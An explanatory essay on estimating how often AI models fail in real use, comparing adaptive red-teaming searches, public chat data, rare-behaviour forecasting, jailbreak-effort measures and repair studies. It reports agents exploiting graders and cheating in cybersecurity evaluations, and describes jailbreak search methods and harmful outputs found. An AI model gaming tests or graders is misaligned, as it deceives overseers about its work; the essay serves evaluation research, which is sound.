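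Test recognition probably doesn't explain why the challenging prompts were such poor predictors, because they came from real conversations. However, the team did not include these prompts, or any from an adaptive generator such as CART's, in this comparison. Generated prompts may be easier to recognise as tests. If they become easier to recognise as a search goes on, part of any change in the pass rate could come from the model recognising more of them.

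### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share what they wrote in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

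*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so even forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones. Errors with WildChat were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks as in the others. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled the work that people now give to AI agents.

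Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an Anthropic program that invents long conversations designed to draw out deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misbehaviour. The two methods had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. So a score from invented, hostile situations can rank models much as ordinary conversations do, even if its percentages are a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use.

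Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't choose between them. Models that behave well in everyday use may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or giving in too easily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehaviour. The comparison has other weaknesses. An OpenAI model judged the WildChat replies, and some of Petri's results came from a chart without model names, which Sheahan and Carroll inferred from release dates. The 11 models also came from several companies and had different release dates. Telling such different models apart is easier than predicting how one release will differ from the last, which the challenging prompts predicted poorly.

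### Fuzzer bugs in real programs

Software engineers have had the same argument about compilers, which translate code into programs a computer can run. A compiler fuzzer generates artificial code and checks whether the compiler translates it correctly. Sceptics say the bugs this exposes hardly matter because the code looks so unlike anything a person would write.

In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this on 45 bugs that had made Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler, silently produce wrong programs. Fuzzers had found 27, users had reported 10 after the compiler mistranslated their code, and a tool that checks parts of the compiler mathematically had found 8. The compiler's developers had already fixed all 45, so the team could compare the versions just before and just after each fix.

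For every bug, the team compiled 309 software packages, totaling about 10 million lines of code, with both versions of the compiler. It first checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code and whether the conditions for the bug arose, then whether the two compiled programs differed. If they did, it ran the package's own tests on both.

| Source of the bugs | Bugs | Bugs that changed at least one package | Share of compilations changed | Test failures |
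|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 12 | 6% | 1 |
| Users | 10 | 2 | 2% | 1 |
| Mathematical checking | 8 | 2 | 7% | 0 |

Bugs found by fuzzers changed real programs more often than those found by users, but hardly any bug from either source made a package fail its tests. When the team examined some of the changed code by hand, they found that many of the changes had no effect on what the program did, and that the others could cause an error only in very unusual circumstances. The packages' tests could have missed some errors, since they typically ran less than half of the code. An extra check on the database program SQLite, which has far more thorough tests, exposed one more failure from a bug found by a fuzzer, in the test code rather than the database.

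Compiler bugs found by fuzzers arose more often than bugs found by users, but the difference may be due to chance. *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (Shape of Code, 2020) reanalyses the results from the view of a sceptic who had expected fuzzer bugs to be rare in practice. It calculates that, even if the source of a bug made no difference, users' bugs would arise as rarely as they did 12% to 18% of the time, depending on the fuzzer. The data therefore don't show that fuzzers find more important bugs than users do, but they also don't support the claim that fuzzers find less important ones.

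Individual bugs varied widely around this average. One bug found by a fuzzer called Csmith changed 202 of the 308 packages that compiled successfully, while 15 of the 27 bugs found by fuzzers changed none. Results also varied by fuzzer. The ten bugs that Csmith found changed 318 of 3,062 compilations, while five bugs found by Orange, which concentrates on complicated arithmetic, changed eight of 1,535. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that such arithmetic is uncommon in real programs. The bugs a fuzzer finds are more likely to matter if its artificial code exercises the same parts of the compiler as real code.

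This result may not apply to adaptive tests of language models. Csmith generates its programs at random and does not steer towards earlier failures. The study shows that artificial inputs can expose relevant bugs, but it did not test whether a search that concentrates on failures would do the same.

### Searching for kinds of request

If a failure's relevance depends on how closely the tests resemble real use, an evaluator can try to keep the search realistic from the start. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) searches for categories of request instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Many users could send a request that fits a category, whereas a search over single prompts may find wording that nobody will ever repeat.

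The team collected 1.4 million real questions from public sources, including WildChat, and had a language model describe ten features of each. It used these to train one model to write plausible categories and another to write questions that fit a given category. To score a category, the program generates 16 questions and sends them to the target model. Another model rates how badly each answer breaks a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist". The category's score is the average rating.

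Two algorithms search for categories with high scores. Category-Level RL uses reinforcement learning to train the category-writing model, rewarding categories that lead to bad answers. The question-writing model doesn't change, so training doesn't push it towards strange wording, unlike the generator in the DeepMind chatbot study that put "invisible" into most of its questions.

The other algorithm, Query-Category Iteration, involves no training. It keeps the five questions that have drawn the worst answers so far and uses a language model to identify what they have in common, which becomes a new category. It then tries questions from random categories and from broader versions of the new category, made by removing some of its features. Any question that draws a worse answer than one of the five replaces it, and the cycle repeats.

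Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with trying categories at random, which they liken to "simulating a deployment". Each method could send 102,400 questions to the target. They tested all 12 principles on Llama 3.1 8B and three of the principles on three other models. Both algorithms beat random sampling every time. On the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the worst category that random sampling found for GPT-4.1-Mini scored 1.5, compared with 10.9 for Category-Level RL and 10.1 for Query-Category Iteration. On supporting illegal behaviour, the scores were −1.6, 2.4 and 2.1, in the same order. Query-Category Iteration improved faster at first but usually finished slightly behind Category-Level RL.

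These scores have no natural unit and can't be converted into failure rates. They also come from searches that allowed questions that openly asked for bad behaviour, and the team says many of the resulting categories looked like jailbreak attempts. To find more innocent categories, it added a filter that gives the lowest score to any question that too plainly invites a bad answer. The filtered searches covered seven models, including three versions of Claude. When asked for useful items for surviving in prison, GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended illegal weapons. When asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars (trade that is unofficial but legal), Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes, such as staging accidents for the insurance.

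A person might ask those questions, but the team did not measure how many people do. The car category also required exactly ten ideas, a numbered or bulleted list, short descriptions and a minimalist style. Each added requirement can raise the failure rate, but it also reduces the number of users who would send such a request.

### Realistic prompts and the propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, instead requires each prompt to be realistic. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train models to write prompts in ordinary language that are meant to draw a specified behaviour from a target model. This requirement rules out the strings of odd characters that some jailbreaks use. The searches found that several open models encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

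Reinforcement learning works badly when success is very rare. If a prompt draws the behaviour once in 2,000 replies, nearly every attempt gets no reward, so the prompt-writing model has almost no signal for separating promising prompts from useless ones. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that Transluce addresses this with a second model that proposes replies showing the behaviour. The program can then use the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target's replies show the behaviour, as a smoother reward.

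A standard bound of this type shows how that is possible. Let *p*(*y*) be the chance that the target gives reply *y* to a certain prompt, and let *q*(*y*) be the chance that the second model proposes it, where the second model proposes only replies that show the behaviour. If *P* is the target's total chance of showing the behaviour, then

log *P* ≥ Σ *q*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

Suppose only two replies show the behaviour, and the target gives them with probabilities of 0.04% and 0.01%, so *P* is 0.05%. If the second model proposes each reply half the time, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.04%. If it proposes them 80% and 20% of the time, in the same proportions as the target, the bound is exactly 0.05%. The program can calculate *p*(*y*) directly from the target model, so it can detect that one prompt is slightly better than another without waiting to sample a rare reply.

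The bound applies to the target's replies to prompts the search wrote. It does not set a minimum for how often users will see the behaviour, because users may never send such prompts. Schwettmann makes the same point about Transluce's methods, and suggests measuring behaviour on real users' conversations or realistic simulations of them.

Transluce's later catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), also doesn't estimate how many people send the kinds of prompt that produce failures. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each in response to a single message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. The team generated many replies to each pattern of prompt and found that some behaviours appeared in 1% of them and others almost every time. Those are failure rates for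 people who send that kind of prompt. The searches also exploited loose definitions. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and people had to review several rounds of results before the judge's verdicts consistently matched theirs.

A developer could estimate how often a failure found by search occurs in ordinary use by counting how many real conversations fit its category. Suppose 20 in a random sample of a million conversations fit, and the target fails on half of such requests. The failure would occur about once in 100,000 conversations, or 100 times a day in a service with 10 million conversations a day. That is close to the rate at which GPT-5.2 produced extremist content. If none of the million fit, the category probably makes up less than about three in a million conversations, and at the same failure rate the service would see at most about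 15 such failures a day. Any requests that fit would also be the kind of naturally drawn cases that testing by betting requires.

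## Average-case, large-scale and worst-case claims

Fifteen failures a day may be tolerable if each is a wrong date in a history answer, but not if each helps someone build a weapon. A developer needs to know how common wrong dates are, but for help with weapons, they need to know whether it will happen at all and whether someone who tries hard can make it happen. These three questions call for average-case, large-scale and worst-case claims, respectively.

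Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model fails when it receives request *x* once, and μ(*x*) the share of use that *x* makes up. An average-case claim is about the average failure rate,

*R* = Σ μ(*x*) *p*(*x*)

A large-scale claim is about what happens over *n* requests drawn from ordinary use. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *R*)ⁿ

A worst-case claim is about the highest failure rate that a searcher can reach with any request in a stated set *S*,

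*W* = max *p*(*x*), over every *x* in *S*

For the assistant with three types of request, *R* is 0.348%, and the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is about 97%. If *S* includes type C, *W* is 60%, and an attacker who sends five type C requests has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How rarity gives way to scale

Suppose a model fails on average once in a million requests. A test of 1,000 random requests has only a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. The chance of at least one failure rises to 63% over a million requests and to more than 99.99% over ten million. People send the most popular models billions of requests a day.

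A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 random tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A service with ten million requests a day could still have up to about 30,000 failures a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how likely the model is to fail on a request, instead of recording a single pass or fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. They first took one reply to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and then drew 10,000 replies at random.

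| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge, whose false alarms also accumulate over 10,000 replies. Still, many requests that look safe in a single test probably have a small chance of producing a harmful reply.

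### Forecasting the worst of many requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly at Anthropic, used these small chances to predict failures that had not yet happened. It defines a query's elicitation probability, *p*(*x*), as the chance that the query draws a given behaviour on one attempt. When the behaviour is a particular sentence, an evaluator can calculate this probability directly from the model, even if the model never produces the sentence during the test.

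Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It gives a rough idea of the worst query to expect among *n*. Jones and colleagues found that for large *n* it often follows

log(1/*Q*(*n*)) = *C* *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. Taking logarithms again turns this into a straight line. The team fitted the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extended it to larger values of *n*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

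Suppose one query in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst in the first 1,000.

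To test the method, the team used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then calculated how likely four models were to answer each query with a specified harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts from a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test queries. The errors in the table are averages on a logarithmic scale.

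| Measure | Line fitted to the ten highest | Curve fitted to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the highest probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts of the highest probability that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in the chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of about 300 |

When the team forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes and models. Since the average error was a factor of 50, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Even with the better method, about a third of the forecasts were too low, which gives a developer false confidence.

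A specified sentence is an artificial target, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked anywhere in each reply for a keyword that indicated dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's failure rate would exceed 50%.

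### Where the test queries come from

These forecasts assume that the test queries are random draws from the deployment distribution. The experiments were designed to meet this condition, with the same model writing the test queries and the later ones from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the test and deployment distributions differ, and they warn that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. Those measurements can't be used to predict the temperature of a different lake, and the forecasts likewise apply only to the distribution from which the test queries were drawn.

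An adaptive search breaks the condition. If 90% of our assistant's tests are type C, an evaluator who treats them as ordinary use will expect almost every group of ten requests to include at least one of type C, which fails 60% of the time. In real use, only about 1% of groups of ten include one. The extrapolation would describe what this generator is likely to find next rather than what users will see, as residual risk does in fuzzing.

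A developer could instead take a random sample of recent conversations, as in deployment simulation, and estimate the elicitation probability of each. The extrapolation would still be long, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and the forecasts that Jones and colleagues checked covered at most about three.

### Estimating from a less safe version of the model

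Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies for a single query. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a less safe version of the model, in which harmful replies are common. To make this version, they add an adjustment to the model's internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. They then weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

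estimate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*y*) *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)

Here *k* is the number of replies sampled, *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the original and the less safe version give reply *y*, and *h*(*y*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original gives one particular harmful reply 0.01% of the time, and the less safe version gives it half the time. Of 1,000 replies from the less safe version, about 500 are harmful. Each counts as 0.0002 of a failure (0.01% divided by 50%), so together they add up to 0.1 failures in 1,000 replies, or 0.01%. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

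This is also importance weighting, but an evaluator with access to both versions can calculate the probability of every reply, whereas the probabilities of generated prompts are unknown. In the experiments, the method needed only 500 to 1,000 replies to match estimates based on 10,000 ordinary replies.

The comparison could not check the smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4, because confirming them would take an infeasible amount of ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

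An evaluator can also blend the two versions in different proportions and extrapolate. Suppose the failure rate is 10% when the original makes up 70% of the blend, 1% at 80%, and 0.1% at 90%. Extending the trend gives 0.01% for the original alone. This requires fewer samples because the evaluator measures only blends where failures are more common, but the trend may not hold up to 100%.

Both approaches can miss failures that the less safe version rarely produces. Suppose the less safe version gives dangerous instructions in English, while the original's rare failures are mostly in French. The English failures would become rarer as the evaluator added more of the original, and the extrapolated rate would leave out most of the real risk. Weighting would be correct on average over many samples, but a small sample would probably contain no French failures.

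### When an attacker chooses the input

Even a perfect forecast for random requests doesn't cover someone who chooses each request after seeing how the model responded to the last one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why the order of moves matters. If attackers choose a method without reference to the model, their inputs have a fixed distribution, which the developer can sample and train against. That distribution is no longer fixed when attackers respond to the model, so the developer needs a claim about *W*.

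That claim depends on choosing a realistic set *S*. Research on image classifiers usually takes *S* to be every small change to the pixels of a randomly chosen picture. Gilmer and colleagues criticise this choice. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and could not find a convincing one. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

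Nobody had broken a leading defence for recognising handwritten digits within its limit on pixel changes. But its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that altered only the background and left each digit easy to read. A cruder attack, which drew random lines across the image, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. So a sound worst-case result for one set of inputs may be irrelevant if attackers can use inputs outside it.

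A defence may also make the classifier worse on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by sending unaltered pictures until one fails. Whether the defence is worthwhile on average depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose it costs *c* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points under attack. If attacks make up a share *a* of inputs, the defence raises overall accuracy when *ag* is greater than (1 − *a*)*c*, or

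*a* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

A defence that lowers accuracy by 3 points on unattacked inputs and raises it by 27 points on attacked ones improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than 3/(3 + 27), or 10%, of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues present a case in which the break-even share was 7.1%.

That case came from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, in which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a classifier to respond similarly to an image and its altered version. They reported 27.9% accuracy against attackers with full access to the model, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier result. Their attacks took at most ten steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) allowed up to 1,000 steps and reduced accuracy to 0.6%, about the same as for an undefended model. With no gain under attack, the break-even share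 rises from 7.1% to 100%, so the defence never gives a net benefit. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released, but the calculation is still only as reliable as the attack used to measure the gain.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the defence that loses 3 points on ordinary inputs and gains 27 on attacks breaks even when attacks make up only 0.11% of inputs.

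Security researchers also object that attackers adapt and need only one success. The share of inputs that are attacks isn't fixed, because more people will use a method that works, and an attacker can try again after failing. This counts against weak defences as well as average-case reasoning. At 28% accuracy under attack, an attacker who can try five different images has a 99.8% chance of at least one success, so even the gain that Kannan and colleagues reported would hardly slow a persistent attacker.

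Ian Goodfellow, who worked on both papers, argues in a dissenting passage of the paper with Gilmer that it is too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. He thinks developers should try to reproduce the conditions of actual use and, for security, pay particular attention to errors that are easy to find and repeat.

### Effort to first failure

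If a determined searcher can eventually make almost any model fail, *W* will be high for all of them and won't help a developer choose between them. Effort to first failure measures how many attempts, hours or dollars it takes to find a failure. Unlike a pass rate, it can't be reported without saying how much searching took place.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the time experts took to find "universal jailbreaks", which work across a range of harmful requests. For requests connected with biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no verdict would have been the same for both models. The jailbreaks also worked about equally well once found, so a pass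 rate measured afterwards would not have reflected most of the difference.

The time from a single search is a noisy measurement. Suppose success is equally likely in every minute of work. If testers search each of two equally secure models once, the times will differ by a factor of five or more in a third of cases, and by a factor of 40 or more in about 5%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the institute's result, but an evaluator would need repeated searches to detect smaller differences. The institute also found that times varied greatly with the developer, the kind of harmful request, and whether attackers could download the model, so one time can't represent a model's security in general.

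FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures an attacker's effort in money. The non-profit research organisation ran the same automated search on four models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one with this search would cost more than $14,000.

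The last figure is a lower limit, since the search ended without a success. FAR.AI says that it does not certify safety and that all the figures depend on its own tools. A better tool could suddenly lower them without any change to the models, and for some models experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. An evaluator should therefore state who or what did the searching and when. They should also compare the effort with what a plausible attacker would spend, because seven hours may deter a casual attacker but won't deter an organised group.

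### Search without an attacker

A system can come under search pressure even if nobody wants it to fail, because any process that tries many inputs and keeps the ones that score well tends to find the scorer's mistakes. Kannan and colleagues give this as a reason to want robust models, since engineers may use a model to choose among possible designs. Gilmer and colleagues connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

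Suppose an AI model grades code and wrongly gives top marks to one bad program in 1,000. If a programmer submits a single bad program, the error will rarely matter. But if an AI agent writes 1,000 bad programs and keeps whichever gets the highest mark, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets top marks. The agent will then keep one that did, even if it doesn't know that the grader has a weakness.

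Agents that try to pass tests sometimes exploit the test itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity abilities. The finding doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, but it is a reason not to assume that an agent's inputs to a grader or monitor resemble a random sample.

Ordinary users also search a little when they rephrase a question the model has refused. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply about once in eight million attempts. For the most effective of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the difference, but direct sampling confirmed that the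 rewordings with the highest estimates drew harmful replies sooner.

A person who asks once and accepts the answer faces roughly the average failure rate. Someone who rewords a request 25 times, or an agent that tries 1,000 solutions, may get much closer to *W*. A developer who uses an assistant to grade an agent's work should therefore test the assistant as if someone were attacking it, even when everyone involved wants it to grade correctly.

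## Whether repairing the failures found lowers risk

Repairing the failures found by an adaptive search should make the system safer to use if those failures are real risks. Suppose a developer repairs every type C failure in the assistant with three types of request. The pass rate on the late mix of adaptive tests, 90% of which are type C, rises from 46% to 99.9%, but failures in ordinary use fall by only 17%, from 34,800 a day to 28,800. Repairing type B failures instead would have removed 57% of the failures in use but raised the adaptive pass rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

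### Faults that users hardly ever meet

Software engineers debated whether repairing failures lowers risk long before language models existed. Ed Adams (1984) examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years. In *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) group the repairs for those failures by how often a typical user would have met each failure.

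| How often a typical user meets the failure | Share of repairs | Share of the failures users meet |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,580 years or more | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| Once in 50 to 500 years | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Once in about 16 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| Once in 5 years or less | 1.4% | 53.7% |

A search that is equally likely to find any fault would therefore lead mostly to repairs of failures that users almost never see. Cobb and Mills calculate that the next repair lengthens the time between failures 21 times as much if testers imitate ordinary use as it does if they try to cover every path through the program. They were promoting a method based on imitating use, and its advantage shrinks once the common faults are gone. Rare faults also matter more in a popular product. With 10,000 users, a failure that each user meets once in 5,000 years happens to somebody about twice a year.

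Repairs can also cause new failures. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most of the failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Suppose a repair removes a failure that occurs once every 5,000 years but has a 1% chance of introducing one that occurs once every five years. On average, it adds ten times as many failures as it removes.

The number of faults found in one part of a program is also a poor guide to how reliable that part will be in use. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a commercial system with hundreds of modules. In both of the releases studied, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that had hardly any failures afterward. Thorough testing may have removed the faults from those modules, or the faults might never have caused failures in use. Fenton and Neil favor the first explanation, but they had no record of how much each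 module had been tested.

### The failure rate left after repair

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compare testing methods by how often the program fails after the developer has repaired everything the tests found. Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that one ordinary use triggers fault *i*, and *d*ᵢ the chance that one test triggers it when testers hunt for faults. A fault remains only if all *T* tests miss it, so the expected failure rate after hunting and repair is

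*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ

If the testers draw their tests at random from ordinary use, *d*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ, and the result is

*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose a program has one common fault that affects 1% of uses and ten rare faults that each affect one use in 100,000, so its initial failure rate is 1.01%. Each test the hunters run has a 5% chance of triggering any given rare fault, but only a 0.1% chance of triggering the common one. Each team runs 100 tests.

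| Testing method | Faults found, on average | Chance of finding the common fault | Failure rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting for faults | 10.0 | 10% | 0.90% |
| Imitating use | 0.6 | 63% | 0.38% |

The hunters find about 16 times as many faults but leave a program that fails more than twice as often. Frankl and colleagues call this kind of case the "debugger's nightmare", because testers keep finding and fixing faults without making the program much more reliable.

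The result depends on which faults the hunters are good at finding. If they also had a 5% chance per test of triggering the common fault, they would leave a failure rate of about 0.006%, far lower than tests that imitate use would. Combining the two methods can also work well. After 1,000 tests that imitate use, the common fault is almost certainly gone, but nearly all the rare ones remain. Another 100 of those tests would leave the failure rate at about one in 10,000, while 100 tests by the hunters would lower it to about one in a million.

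Hunting for faults can leave a program with a lower average failure rate than testing that imitates use, yet be less likely to make it reliable enough. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has a large fault affecting 1% of uses and five small ones affecting 0.1% each. The hunters run one test in each of six parts of the program, with a 50% chance of triggering each small fault and a 1% chance of triggering the large one. They have a 97% chance of finding at least one fault, compared with 9% for testers who run six tests imitating use. After repairs, the average failure rate is also slightly lower for the hunters (1.24% against 1.44%). But getting the rate down to 1% or below requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones, and the hunters have only a 4.1% chance of doing that, compared with 5.8% for the other testers.

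These calculations treat all failures as equally harmful. They also use the failure rate among ordinary users, although an attacker can trigger a rare fault at will. For a security claim, realistic tests are those that imitate attackers, and a deliberate search for failures may do that well.

Frankl and colleagues also assume that every repair works and introduces no new failures. They admit this is unrealistic, since two programmers may respond to the same failure with different changes, one fixing many related inputs and the other only a few. With a language model, it is even harder to know which other inputs a repair affects, because developers often repair the model by training it on examples of the failure.

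### Training on questions that fooled a model

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this kind of repair in an experiment. Online workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answered. The team randomly assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to write questions that would fool a model, with a bonus of 15 cents for each one that did. The study cost about $50,000 and collected more than 150,000 questions.

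The team then trained models on three equally large sets of questions about the same passages: questions that had fooled the language model BERT, a random sample of questions by the same workers whether or not they had fooled BERT, and ordinary questions. The table shows how often another model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the official answer after each kind of training. The figures are averages over three existing test sets that people had written to fool models, and over 12 unfamiliar sets on subjects ranging from biomedicine to trivia.

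| Training questions (about 11,300 in each set) | Tests written to fool models | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, picked at random | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 43.9% |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT made RoBERTa better at similar tests, but on 11 of 12 unfamiliar tests it did worse than after training on ordinary questions. The exception, DROP, was also written to fool models. When BERT was trained instead, it improved less, and less consistently, on tests written to fool models, and training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 unfamiliar tests.

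Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT seems to have caused much of the harm. For RoBERTa, it did not improve scores on the tests written to fool models, and it lowered scores on the others by more than four points. The selection also changed what the questions were about. In comparable samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of those written to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. BERT was probably good at such questions, so a developer who trained a new model only on BERT's failures would include few questions about dates.

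Mixing the randomly picked questions with 23,100 questions from an existing dataset worked better. RoBERTa then scored about eight points higher on the tests written to fool models, and less than one point lower on the unfamiliar tests, than when the team added ordinary questions instead. This suggests that developers who repair a model by training should keep the questions it passed and include plenty of ordinary ones.

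### Repairing over many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran the search only once. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, repeated it for 20 rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote sentences, some definitely true according to the paragraph and some not. One group tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Another tried to fool the original model throughout, and a control group wrote sentences without seeing any model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. Other workers checked whether each sentence was labeled correctly, and the team trained on all the sentences that passed, whether or not they had fooled the model.

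To measure the effect, experts wrote about 1,000 new test sentences for the same paragraphs without using a model. Training on the control group's sentences gave the best results after each of the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written against the constantly updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the control group's sentences, although people still did better, at 93.2%. Sentences written to fool a model cost about twice as much each.

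The benefit did not extend to two standard tests with different passages, where all three kinds of training gave about the same accuracy as the starting model. Wallace and colleagues found that many rounds of search and repair help with new questions about familiar paragraphs, while Kaushik and colleagues found that one round can make a model worse on unfamiliar paragraphs. The models in both studies are much smaller than current ones, which may generalise better from the failures they are trained on. A developer can check this by retesting the repaired model.

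### Retesting after a repair

Rerunning the failed tests, as many developers would do first, shows whether the repaired model now handles those prompts, but not whether it is safer. Some of the failures were bad luck and would have disappeared without a repair (regression to the mean). The model may also have learned the right answers to those prompts but still fail when someone rephrases them.

A better comparison is to run a fresh search on the repaired model, with the same generator, judge and number of tests. The evaluator should also run a fresh search on the old model, since the first search may have found more failures than usual by chance.

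Suppose the original search finds 60 failures in 1,000 tests, and the repaired model passes 58 of those 60 prompts. If a fresh search finds 62 failures in the old model and 55 in the repaired one, the repair has fixed most of the known failures but done little to make failures harder to find. Even if every test were independent, chance would often produce a difference of seven. If the fresh search instead finds only 20 failures in the repaired model, the improvement probably extends beyond the prompts the developer fixed. Because one lucky discovery can lead an adaptive search to many similar failures, the evaluator should repeat the search several times on each model.

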